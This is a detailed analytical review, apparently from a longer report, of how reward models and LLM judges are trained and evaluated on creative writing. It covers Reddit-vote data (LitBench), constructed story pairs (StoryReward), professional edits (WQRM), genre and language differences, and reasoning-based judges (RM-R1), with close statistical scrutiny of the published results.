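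Trained on the full training set, a scalar reward model based on Llama 8B reached 78% accuracy, and a generative one that outputs only a letter was about as accurate. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and an untrained Llama 8B reached 58%. Training on votes raised a small model from well below the best commercial judges of early 2025 to five points above the most accurate one. With 2,480 pairs, the five-point gap is about four standard errors, though repeated stories make the uncertainty somewhat larger.

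The trained models had more than 40,000 examples of what this forum rewards, while the judges had only a prompt, so the gap doesn't mean that the trained models understand fiction better than Claude. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or wordplay, and losers were often dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally set the losers apart. A judge that valued restraint over jokes would be less accurate on this test.

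A much larger model was only slightly more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. The model matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. This suggests that a bigger model alone won't raise accuracy on these labels by much, though the comparison with the 78% isn't exact because the test pairs differ and the larger model had about half as many training pairs.

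### Do votes measure quality or popularity?

The main objection to LitBench is that Reddit users vote for reasons other than a story's quality. Fein and colleagues accept this, citing research that links voting on social networks to personal and social motives, including altruism. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. Raychev and colleagues likewise describe the labels as preferences inferred from votes, since no reader had to compare the two stories in a pair.

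Luck also affects the closest pairs. The filters allow a story with 14 votes to beat one with 10. If two equally good stories attract votes at random at the same average rate, the difference between totals of this size has a standard deviation of about 5 votes (the square root of 24), so a lead of 4 can easily arise by chance. Many losing stories have close to 10 votes, but winners often have far more than 14, so this affects only part of the data.

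How much extra votes harm a reward model depends on whether their cause is visible in the story. The hour of posting and the author's fame add errors to the labels, but a model that sees only the text has little chance to learn them. If punchlines attract votes, the model can learn to score other stories higher for having them. That may be useful for judging entertaining short fiction, but not for judging elegies.

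Fein and colleagues answered the objection with an experiment on stories that had no votes. They took 40 prompts from LitBench, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each, and used their Llama reward model to find the highest- and lowest-scoring story. The 46 online workers who compared the two preferred the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

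So the reward model learned something that people outside Reddit also value, but the effect is small for such an extreme comparison. If the scores of 64 stories follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two stories picked at random. Agreement on ordinary pairs of AI stories is therefore probably closer to 50%. The 57% is also uncertain by at least 2 points, because it comes from only 40 prompts and about 460 judgements, with 10 to 13 workers per pair. The experiment supports Fein and colleagues' claim that votes contain information about quality, but it doesn't show that the reward model's 78% accuracy on Reddit stories applies to AI stories.

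### Pairs constructed from human and AI stories

Votes are available only where many people have read several stories on the same prompt. For StoryReward, Xia and colleagues instead constructed most of their story pairs by assuming which story is better. They describe the resulting 93,729 pairs as capturing human preferences. About 46,000 of them came from three methods that start from human writing.

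Premise back-generation produced about 6,000 pairs of stories. The researchers paired stories from the Chinese website Douban that shared a genre or came from the same author's column. GPT-4o read their titles and abstracts and wrote a premise that could have led to both. The researchers counted the story with more readers as better, but the number of readers may depend more on a story's title and subject than on the writing, because people usually decide whether to open a story before reading it.

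Prompt-guided rewriting produced about 30,000 pairs. A language model rewrote part of a human story, such as its ending, and the original counted as better. Xia and colleagues say that the rewriting was meant to damage the story, for instance by disrupting its plot or its characters' motives. But most of their published example prompts are for something else. One is for an ending that keeps the style and the characters' motives consistent, and another is for prose that is "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical". If these prompts are typical, the losing stories are often a language model's attempts to improve the original, and the pairs mainly train a reward model to prefer the human original over an AI revision. That preference could still be useful, since professional writers often cut ornate wording from AI prose.

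Human-guided continuation produced about 10,000 preference pairs. For each pair, one language model rewrote and extended part of a human story, and another wrote a story from the title alone. The guided version was labeled as better. The researchers had first used the human text itself as the better story, but a reward model trained that way scored below 30% on StoryRMB, at best slightly above chance. They think it had learned superficial differences between human and AI wording. Having language models write both stories kept the reward model from relying on those differences.

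The remaining pairs, about half, contain only AI-written stories. In some, a large language model picked the better of two stories by smaller models. In others, a larger model's story automatically counted as better than a smaller model's. These labels reflect language models' preferences or an assumption that larger models write better stories, rather than human readers' opinions.

Xia and colleagues checked each of these assumptions on only 20 samples, one set to confirm that the original stories were better than the rewrites and another to confirm that guided continuations were better than unguided ones. Even if all 20 samples supported an assumption, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. For the rewrites alone, that would mean about 4,200 wrong labels. That many wrong labels wouldn't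 ruin the training, but 20 samples also can't rule out a more systematic problem, such as a type of rewriting that usually improves the story.

### What StoryReward learned

Xia and colleagues trained two versions, both with 8 billion parameters. The one based on Qwen3 picked the labelled winner in 75.0% of StoryRMB's sets, and the one based on Llama 3.1 in 61.4%, so the same training data gave results almost 14 points apart depending on the starting model. GPT-4o, the best LLM judge they tested, reached 66.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75.0% accuracy in choosing among four stories is equivalent to about 90% in choosing between two.

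Detecting human writing could account for much of these scores, as it could for WQRM's. A model that always picked the human story in the 509 sets that have one and guessed in the other 624 would score 58.7%, nearly as much as the Llama version. The Qwen version must have learned more than how to detect human writing, because even if it got every set with a human story right, it must also have picked the winner in at least 55% of the sets with only AI stories, where guessing gives 25%. For the Llama version, that minimum is only 30%.

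The Qwen version also chose stories with more varied sentence lengths than the labelled winners (kurtosis was 11.8% higher), whereas ArmoRM had favoured sentences of similar length. Xia and colleagues suggest that StoryReward learned from human stories to treat varied sentence length as a sign of quality. A language model trained with such a reward might learn to mix very short and very long sentences without writing a better story.

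To find out which pairs mattered, the researchers took each human-based method in turn and replaced its pairs with the same number of pairs in which a larger model's story ranked above a smaller model's. The table gives the averages they reported and the averages calculated from their scores for the five qualities, weighted by the number of sets.

| Pairs replaced | Number | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from the five scores |
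|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| Premise back-generation | 6,000 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Human-guided continuation | 10,000 | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Prompt-guided rewriting | 30,000 | 69.9% | 69.4% |

The two columns differ by up to a point, so at least some of the published numbers must be wrong. In the second column, replacing the only pairs with real readership figures didn't lower accuracy, perhaps partly because those stories are Chinese and StoryRMB's human stories are English. Only replacing the rewrites changed accuracy by well over the standard error of about 1.3 points. The rewrites were also by far the largest group, so a rewritten pair wasn't necessarily more useful than a pair of another kind. Without them, StoryReward was still more accurate than GPT-4o, which suggests that much of its accuracy on this benchmark doesn't depend on any single kind of human evidence.

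### Rewards for meeting requirements

Whether a text follows instructions is easier to judge than its quality. A prompt may ask for three paragraphs, two metaphors and the voice of a historian, and a response either meets each requirement or doesn't. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model only on whether responses meet such requirements, without any human preference labels.

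One method creates training data by removing requirements from the prompt. A language model writes one response to the full prompt and others to versions with some requirements missing. The reward model then scores all the responses against the full prompt, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss raises the score of the first response above the rest. If the prompt asks for a humorous story under 150 words that ends with a question, a response written without the last requirement probably won't end with a question. If it does so by chance, the label is wrong or at least unjustified.

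The test set uses the same idea. DeepSeek-R1 answered each of 550 prompts five times, with zero to four of the prompt's five requirements removed. The correct ranking orders the responses from fewest requirements removed to most. Ren and colleagues measure agreement with this ranking using Kendall's tau, which converts directly into the share of response pairs in the right order.

| Model or rater | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
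|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.957 | 97.9% |
| Ren and colleagues' reward model, 7B | 0.946 | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as an LLM judge | 0.936 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as an LLM judge | 0.854 | 92.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 91.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 87.7% |

These figures are much higher than any on literary quality, and even the general-purpose Skywork models got about 90% of pairs right. The scores are high because the task has mostly clear answers. The three human annotators had backgrounds in computer science and were told to rank responses by how many requirements they met, not by general impressions such as fluency. Their near-perfect agreement with the ranking confirms that the answers are mostly clear, but it isn't evidence that the ranking matches anyone's taste in prose.

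Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 92.7% to 97.3%, about level with an untrained judge ten times its size, so the practical benefit is mainly that the smaller model is cheaper to run. The result also held when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test responses, with tau at 0.925 and 0.912 respectively. But all these tests use the same method of removing requirements, so they don't show whether the model can choose between two stories that both do what the prompt asks. This limitation matters more for fiction, where readers usually care about that choice, than for a product description or a report, where meeting the requirements may be most of what is needed.

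### Written critiques and labels from other models

A preference label records which text is better but not why. Because there are only two possible answers, a generative reward model often picks the right text after giving a bad reason, and ordinary training then reinforces both the choice and the reason. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to reduce this problem. Its training data combine 12,000 pairs with written critiques and 48,000 with labels only, including pairs from LitBench.

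A second model, which learned from the human critiques, lists the points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. It then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points correct, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when it picks the right text, so a persuasive argument for the wrong text gets no bonus.

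Li and colleagues report improvements on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench and the LM Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark. The improvement on LitBench comes partly from training on similar pairs, though the methods they compare with also had access to preference data. All the critiques come from HelpSteer3, a general collection of preferences about chatbot responses, so the model had to generalize to fiction without critiques by writers or editors. Critiques from professional writers might be more useful for fiction, and the experts' explanations in the imitation experiment would be a good source.

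Language models can also supply the labels. To train its story reward model, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet vote on which story was better, and kept only the pairs with high agreement. This method is cheap and gives consistent labels, but the labels can share a bias. If all the models prefer the same stock phrases, their agreement will make that preference look more certain.

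Consistent labels are also easier to predict, which can make a reward model look more accurate than it is. Raychev and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter model to relabel human-written stories, then trained smaller models on the new labels. One with 4 billion parameters matched the new labels 83.2% of the time, while the large model matched Reddit votes 79% of the time. The 83.2% measures how well the small model predicts the large model's choices. If the small model's disagreements with the large model were unrelated to the large model's mistakes, the small model would match the votes only about 69% of the time (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

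### Cost, noise and what the pairs can teach

Expert edits are the most expensive labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which usually took about three hours, so each pair cost $4 and took about seven minutes. At this rate, WQRM's 1,000 training pairs would cost about $4,000, and a dataset the size of LitBench would cost about $175,000. LitBench's own labels were free because they came from existing votes by Reddit readers. The constructed pairs need no new human labels, only computing time and existing stories or prompts.

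| Source of labels | Main source of error | What the winner usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Professional edits | The winner always contains human wording | Fewer clichés, less needless exposition, clearer sentences |
| Reddit votes | Exposure, luck and social motives | A story that appeals to one forum |
| Constructed pairs | Assumptions with little human checking | Human wording, human guidance or a larger model's prose |
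| Removed requirements | A response may meet a missing requirement anyway | Closer adherence to the prompt |

An edited pair also gives more precise information than a pair of separate stories. The two paragraphs in a LAMP pair share most of their content and differ by about eight edits, so whatever made one better must be in those edits. Two Reddit stories may share only the prompt. The one with more votes could have earned them for its premise, humour, ending or a single sentence, and a model needs many pairs to learn which differences matter. The precision of edited pairs may be why WQRM could learn from only 1,000 of them.

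LAMP's editors worked on single paragraphs, where they could remove a cliché or fix a confusing sentence but couldn't repair a plot, so LAMP offers almost no evidence about what makes a whole story work. The Reddit votes in LitBench reflect whole stories, which average about 550 words. People wrote both stories in each pair, so recognising AI text gives a reward model no advantage. But for the same reason, LitBench's training pairs contain few if any examples of the faults typical of AI prose, which a reward model has to detect when it chooses between a language model's drafts.

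## Does accuracy on one kind of writing carry over to another?

Accuracy on one kind of writing often doesn't carry over to another. WQRM, a reward model trained on professional writers' edits, matches such writers' preferences on 72.6% of pairs of AI-written paragraphs, but it does no better than guessing on ordinary users' votes or on the long stories in StoryRMB. The LitBench and StoryReward models did better on new material, though the tests resembled their training data or compared extreme cases. Accuracy also varies by genre, but the largest reported differences come from samples of only 11 to 29 pairs.

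### Tests outside a model's own data

Developers usually test a writing-specific reward model on data much like its training data. For example, *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model on LitBench and 6,000 samples from a Chinese collection of greetings, then tested it on both collections. The table compares such results with the available tests on other data.

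| Reward model | Training data | Result on similar data | Result on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 1,000 AI paragraphs edited by professionals | 72.6% on LAMP-test | 51.0% on LM Arena, 24.0% on StoryRMB (guessing gives 25%) |
| LitBench, Llama 8B | 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories | 78% on later Reddit stories | Online workers chose its preferred AI story 57% of the time |
| StoryReward, Qwen version | 93,729 constructed pairs | 75.0% on StoryRMB | Rival models chose a better story in under 30% of contests |
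| Wei and colleagues, 8B | LitBench and greetings | 80.7% on LitBench, 99.4% on greetings | None reported |
| Li and colleagues, 12B | 60,000 mixed pairs, some from LitBench | 69.6% on LitBench | 65.2% on LM Arena |

Wei and colleagues' results show that one model can learn two kinds of writing together, but not that learning one helps with the other. The greetings are also an easy test, since the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 94.4% on them before any preference training.

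WQRM's result on StoryRMB is surprising because human stories are the labelled winners in 509 of the 1,133 sets. On Synthetic Mirror, WQRM preferred the human paragraph 99.8% of the time. If it had preferred the human story that often on StoryRMB, it would have scored at least 45%, even if it got every other set wrong. It scored 24.0%, so it chose the human story in at most 53% of the 509 sets, and probably far fewer. The way it distinguishes *New Yorker* fiction from AI imitations apparently doesn't work on amateur Reddit stories.

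Xia and colleagues sorted the StoryRMB sets by the quality that most clearly separated the winner from the rest. WQRM was right in 31.1% of the sets where that quality was fluency, about two standard errors above guessing, but in only 16.6% of those where it was coherence, about three standard errors below. This fits WQRM's training on single paragraphs, where a professional can repair a sentence but has no plot to keep consistent.

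WQRM did better when the raters were again professional writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy and used a second model to write 20 revisions of each. Nine writers then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision that WQRM scored highest. WQRM's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft, and it came first in all three genres. Individual writers agreed with WQRM 55% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

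This is fairly good evidence that WQRM's preferences extend to marketing copy. However, the model that wrote the revisions had learned from the same professional edits as WQRM, so the texts probably differed in ways that WQRM had already been trained to judge.

### Does training on Reddit votes help elsewhere?

Li and colleagues tested their models on both LitBench and LM Arena. Some versions learned from a mixture that included LitBench pairs, and one learned only from preferences about chatbot responses. Comparing them gives a rough idea of whether the Reddit stories helped. These are the results for a 12-billion-parameter model:

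| Training | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Chatbot preferences with critiques, no LitBench | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Full mixture, rewarded for correct choices | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Full mixture, with the researchers' own critique method | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Training without LitBench improved the LM Arena score by 2.0 points, and ordinary training on the full mixture improved it by 2.3. The standard error is about one point, so these gains are indistinguishable. A 4-billion-parameter model had similarly close gains of 1.0 and 0.6 points. The researchers' own method improved both models' scores by more than five points, which is therefore better evidence that the method helps than that the Reddit stories do. Ordinary training on the mixture also barely changed accuracy on LitBench, so the mixture may have contained too few Reddit pairs to have much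 effect.

A comparison of six public reward models is more encouraging, because those that scored higher on LitBench also tended to score higher on LM Arena, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and LM Arena was about −0.7. For example, CE-RM-4B scored 70.8% on RewardBench 2 but had the lowest scores of the six on both writing tests, while UltraRM-13B scored only 53.1% on RewardBench 2 and had the highest LitBench score, 69.8%. A developer choosing among these six for creative writing would have done better to use LitBench, which is based on Reddit votes, than the more general RewardBench 2. But with only six models, a correlation as strong as 0.8 would arise by chance slightly more than one time in twenty.

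Fein and colleagues found that online workers agreed with a LitBench model 57% of the time, but they used extreme pairs of AI stories, so the result is weak evidence about agreement on ordinary pairs.

StoryReward has a somewhat stronger result on ordinary choices. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. The researchers compared the stories that different reward models selected. StoryReward's selection ranked below the other model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. If two models chose at random, each would lose about 47% of the time, and the rest would be ties.

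The rankings came from people, so they are better evidence than StoryRMB's partly automatic labels. But the same Llama model had written some of StoryReward's training stories, so StoryReward was already familiar with its style. The contests also only compare two models' choices, so both could have selected mediocre stories. On StoryRMB, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward may struggle to find the best of several similar, high-quality AI stories, as best-of-n selection requires.

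In another test, StoryReward chose among stories written by a smaller Llama model for prompts from EQ-Bench, a separate writing benchmark. The stories it chose scored higher than those chosen by other reward models, but a language model assigned the scores, so this is weaker evidence of what human readers prefer.

### Length, raters and authorship

WQRM's failures could have several causes, because its test sets differ in more than one respect.

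| Test set | Words per text | Source of the labels | Texts compared | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP-test | 200–400 | Professional writers | AI text, some of it edited by people | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | 200–400 | Assumed | Famous authors and students | 67.3% |
| Art or Artifice | 1,500–3,000 | Experts | *New Yorker* and AI stories | 80.6% |
| LM Arena | 200–2,500 | Ordinary users | AI responses | 51.0% |
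| StoryRMB | About 3,000 on average | Language models and English students | Reddit and AI stories | 24.0% (of four) |

Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because WQRM did well on the long stories in Art or Artifice. But those stories came from the *New Yorker* and older AI models, so WQRM could have done well by telling human from AI text, even if it has trouble with long texts.

Other evidence on length is mixed. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across preferences, reports that scalar models picked the best response 56.1% of the time for chat but 45.2% for writing. One generative model's pairwise accuracy was 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing, and *RMGAP* suggests that the length of the writing responses, 1,454 tokens on average, may have distracted it. But chat and writing differ in much more than length. Chen and colleagues found that, within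 creative writing, LLM judges did no worse on longer pairs. A similar comparison for scalar reward models would be useful.

Raters are a more likely cause of WQRM's failure on LM Arena. Users' votes are noisy, but they contain a preference that WQRM missed. It scored 51.0%, while the best model by Li and colleagues predicted 65.2% of the same votes. OpenAI's o3, used as an LLM judge, had the opposite pattern, scoring 59.6% on LM Arena and 41.4% on LAMP-test.

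Even so, LM Arena compares separate responses of very different lengths, whereas LAMP-test compares versions of the same paragraph. Asking professional writers to judge a few hundred LM Arena pairs would separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the texts. If WQRM agreed with the writers much more often than with the users, the difference in taste would be the main cause.

Ordinary users may also differ too much to share one taste. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on pairs of AI responses. The researchers ranked the language models by each person's votes and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with one statistical method and 0.43 with another. This large gap suggests that individual rankings are hard to estimate, so people probably disagree less than the 0.04 implies.

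Who wrote the text matters most in StoryRMB and Synthetic Mirror. WQRM scores almost perfectly on Synthetic Mirror but fails on StoryRMB, so even a strong preference for human writing may apply only to particular human authors or AI models. Testing WQRM on the same *New Yorker* paragraphs, but against text by the newer AI models in StoryRMB, would help identify which. If it still chose the *New Yorker* paragraphs, the amateur authors would be the more likely cause of its failure on StoryRMB.

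### Genre differences and small samples

WritingPreferenceBench divides its 1,800 pairs into eight broad genres, and *Beyond Correctness* reports that a single model's accuracy can vary by more than 40 percentage points between them. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. The paper concludes that reward models rely on unstable, genre-specific rules instead of general principles of good writing.

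Some of these samples are small. Apart from one score that looks like a rounding error, the Chinese poetry scores are all multiples of 1/11, which implies 11 pairs. AceMath's 18.2% is two pairs out of 11, and its 61.5% is eight out of 13. The table gives the number of pairs implied by the LLM judges' scores, along with the average accuracy of the 14 judges.

| Genre | English pairs | Judges' average | Chinese pairs | Judges' average |
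|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 62% | 107 | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 60% | 118 | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56% | 59 | 61% |
| Fiction | 321 | 53% | 172 | 66% |
| "Funny" | 205 | 49% | 109 | 45% |
| Poetry | 25 | 65% | 11 | 56% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32% | 11 | 62% |
| Role-playing | 29 | 50% | 13 | 47% |

These numbers add up to the published totals of 1,200 and 600. The reward models' scores imply slightly different sizes for the larger genres, including 184 pairs of Chinese fiction, so some pairs seem to have changed genre between the two sets of results. *Beyond Correctness* states that each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but Chinese poetry and scripts have only about half that.

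Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 15 points for 11 pairs and 10 points for 25. If a model were right half the time in every genre, chance alone would still produce an average gap of roughly 30 points between its best and worst Chinese genres, and about 20 points in English. AceMath's 43-point gap is larger than that average but not extraordinary. Another range that the paper highlights, from 21.7% to 81.8% for Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, compares English scripts with Chinese poetry, and the 21.7% comes from the row that appears to be a copying error.

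The English script results are harder to attribute to chance. Three of the 14 judges each got only four of 23 pairs right, and someone guessing at random would score that low about once in 770 attempts. Yet the judges averaged 62% on Chinese scripts, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B got 18 of the 23 English pairs right. The judges therefore seem to have shared a preference that conflicted with the annotators' choices on these pairs. A new set of English scripts, with different annotators, would show whether the conflict extends beyond them.

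In Chinese, all 14 judges were more accurate on fiction than on promotional writing, by 17 to 38 points. The average gap of 28 points is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate generative reward model, also did 30 points better on fiction. The four scalar reward models had a gap of only about five points, which could be chance.

In English, however, the judges did slightly better on promotional writing than on fiction, so fiction isn't easier to judge in general. The two languages had different prompts and annotators, and either difference could have changed which texts won.

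### Poetry

The English poetry pairs offer some evidence that reward models can judge poems. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators on 23 of the 25 pairs, which almost never happens by guessing. RM-Mistral-7B agreed on 18, and guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. The smaller Skywork model agreed on 14, which is close to chance. Every LLM judge agreed with the annotators on at least half of the pairs.

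It is less clear what these models were recognising. One published prompt calls for a poem about a broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. The poem must open with sensory details, present the refrigerator as a guardian of family memories, and use personification or metaphor. A poem could win partly by following these directions well. AI models wrote all the poems, so the results don't show whether a reward model would recognise an excellent poem by a person.

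The annotators had shown some familiarity with the genres, but they didn't have to be poets. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't compare its reward models with practising poets, and the WQRM, LitBench and StoryReward papers report no separate results for poetry. A comparison with poets should be possible, because expert writers agreed well when ranking poems and prose in a 1982 study by Teresa Amabile, which Fein and colleagues cite. It would need several hundred pairs, since 100 would leave a standard error of five points.

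### Persuasive essays

WritingPreferenceBench includes argumentative essays, but the published results don't show how well reward models judge them. The benchmark groups essays with meeting minutes, CVs and product manuals as functional documents, and it puts speeches, debate scripts and advertisements in promotional writing. A model could score well on functional documents by recognising well-organised manuals, even if it couldn't distinguish a convincing argument from a weak one.

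Under the guidelines for functional documents, annotators consider whether arguments are clear, logical and well supported. One published prompt calls for an essay of at least 800 words on "looking back" and "moving forward" that discusses both attitudes and explains how to balance them. The essay must also cite a historical figure and connect that person to a current issue or personal experience. This resembles a school exercise, and an essay could meet all the requirements without changing anyone's mind.

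Perceived quality and persuasiveness may differ considerably. Readers may admire an elegant essay without changing their opinion, or change it after reading a plain list of facts. To test a reward model on persuasion, researchers would need to measure readers' opinions before and after they read an essay, then check whether higher-scoring essays changed opinions more. WritingPreferenceBench and the Writing Quality Benchmark don't measure this. The marketing test of WQRM didn't measure persuasion either, because the nine writers ranked the copy by overall quality and nobody checked whether it sold anything.

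For promotional writing in Chinese, the LLM judges agreed with the annotators only 38% of the time, almost three standard errors below chance, so they tended to prefer the copy that the annotators rated lower. Without data on readers' responses, we can't tell whether the judges or the annotators preferred the more persuasive copy.

### Humour

The "funny" genre has enough pairs for a useful comparison, with 205 in English and 109 in Chinese. The judges averaged 49% in English and 45% in Chinese, neither clearly different from guessing. Some reward models did better in English, with RM-Mistral-7B scoring 64.9% and RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scoring 72.9%, but the smaller Skywork model scored 52.2%.

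But this genre covers only certain kinds of humour. Its categories include internet slang, gaming jokes, hip-hop culture and fan fiction, and its guidelines list absurdity, puns and irony as qualities to look for. One published prompt is for a fragmented stream of consciousness, set in the world of the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, about whether loneliness or the loss of the self is more frightening. A good response to that prompt might not be funny. The results are therefore better evidence about writing from internet subcultures than about jokes, satire or comic stories in general.

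Reddit votes may be a better source of evidence on humour, because winning stories in LitBench often have punchlines or wordplay. A reward model trained on these votes has probably learned something about what that forum's readers find funny. However, Fein and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for comic stories, and a twist can win votes without being a joke. Researchers could measure accuracy on comic stories directly by labelling the comic pairs in the test set. To learn whether the model can recognise the funnier of two jokes, rather than just the presence of one, they would need pairs in which both stories try to be funny.

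### English and Chinese

Most models did better in English than in Chinese, but usually not by much. The 14 judges averaged 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81.8% in English to 73.3% in Chinese, and RM-Mistral-7B fell from 62.6% to 55.6%. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce, since the standard error of the difference is about 2 to 2.5 points. The 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored almost the same in both languages.

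In *Beyond Correctness*, judges that score well in English tend to score well in Chinese. The correlation is about 0.8, and Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the top two in both languages. Overall accuracy seems to carry over between these languages better than performance on particular genres does, although the paper finds no consistent pattern across languages and suggests that imbalances in training data explain the differences. However, a preference for their own texts could have raised the top two judges' scores in both languages.

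The lower Chinese scores may have causes other than a weaker understanding of Chinese writing. A bias towards length would help a model more in English, where the average winning text is 73% longer than the average losing one, than in Chinese, where it is 28% longer. The two languages also had different annotators, whose tastes may have differed even though bilingual experts checked a sample for equivalent scoring standards.

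The Chinese prompts also followed Mandarin writing conventions and weren't simply translations, which makes them more realistic but harder to compare with the English ones. Having the same bilingual readers judge each pair in both the original and a professional translation would give a better estimate of the effect of language. They would need to judge both versions because translation could make one text in a pair better or worse.

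## Do written reasoning and explicit criteria help a reward model judge writing?

Written reasoning helps some reward models judge writing and makes others worse, possibly depending on how they learned to reason. The best reasoning model scores 81.8% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, but closely related models score no higher than a good scalar model, which outputs only a number. On a large set of Reddit stories, a model that used 144 explicit criteria predicted readers' votes better than chance, but clearly worse than a model trained directly on the stories and votes.

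### The model that scored 81.8%

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained generative reward models that reason in writing before choosing between two responses. Each model first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task, such as mathematics, or as ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and checks both responses against its solution. For chat, which presumably includes requests for stories, it writes a rubric for that prompt, weights each criterion and compares the responses, quoting from them.

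Training has two stages. The model first learns to reproduce about 8,700 explanations in which a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, justifies the labelled winner. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning but is rewarded only for its verdict, receiving 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Some versions start from DeepSeek's existing reasoning models and skip the first stage. The training pairs cover chat, code and mathematics, with no separate collection of writing.

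The table compares three RM-R1 models with two scalar ones. The last column is each model's average on RewardBench and two other general benchmarks.

| Model | Type | English writing | Chinese writing | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 79.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 69.2% |
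| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% | 77.5% |

*Beyond Correctness* compares the 81.8% with an average of 52.7% for scalar models and concludes that judging writing requires intermediate reasoning. But the 81.8% is one model's score in its better language, while the 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages. The three generative models average about 65% over both languages, so their lead is 12 points rather than 29.

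Most of the remaining lead comes from one model. The other two generative models average 58.1%, slightly below RM-Mistral-7B's 59.1%, and the weakest trails RM-Mistral by more than five points in both languages. The paper also claims that larger generative models are steadier across genres, citing a fall in standard deviation from 9.8 to 5.5, but this compares the small model's Chinese scores with the large model's English scores. Within Chinese, the standard deviation rises from 9.8 to 13.2.

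RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead is far too large to be chance. Much of its training data came from a collection that Skywork had assembled for its own reward models. Skywork's scalar model does better on the general benchmarks but 29 points worse on English writing, which is some evidence that reasoning helped. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of RM-R1 also reasons and trails by 19 points. The copied explanations may have made the difference, or Qwen2.5 may have been a better starting point for judging prose. Testing the Qwen version before and after each stage of training would help show which is right.

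The way *Beyond Correctness* tested RM-R1 may also have affected its result. The protocol counts the text with the higher score as a reward model's choice, but RM-R1 gives one verdict on each pair instead of scoring each text. The protocol doesn't specify the order in which RM-R1 saw the texts. If the winning texts usually came first, position bias could have improved its result. Showing each pair in both orders would rule this out.

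The RM-R1 family has not stood out on other writing tests. Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, which scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on LM Arena. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 67.0% and 59.6% without further training as a judge. Li and colleagues did not test the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, so its 81.8% still needs to be confirmed on a second set of writing.

### Learning to reason by imitation

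Fein and colleagues found that their generative reward models did worse on LitBench when they wrote out their reasoning first. The models matched Reddit votes 72% of the time with reasoning, and 78% when they output only the letter of the story they preferred. With 2,480 test pairs, a six-point drop is much larger than chance would usually produce. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories.

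The training method could also be responsible. The reasoning version learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, and this kind of training normally gives every token equal weight. GPT-4.1's explanations as a judge had an average length of about 200. If the training explanations were similar, the verdict made up less than 1% of the text the model learned to reproduce. The model could therefore have learned to write like GPT-4.1 without getting better at predicting votes. It may also have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences, which matched only 70% of the votes.

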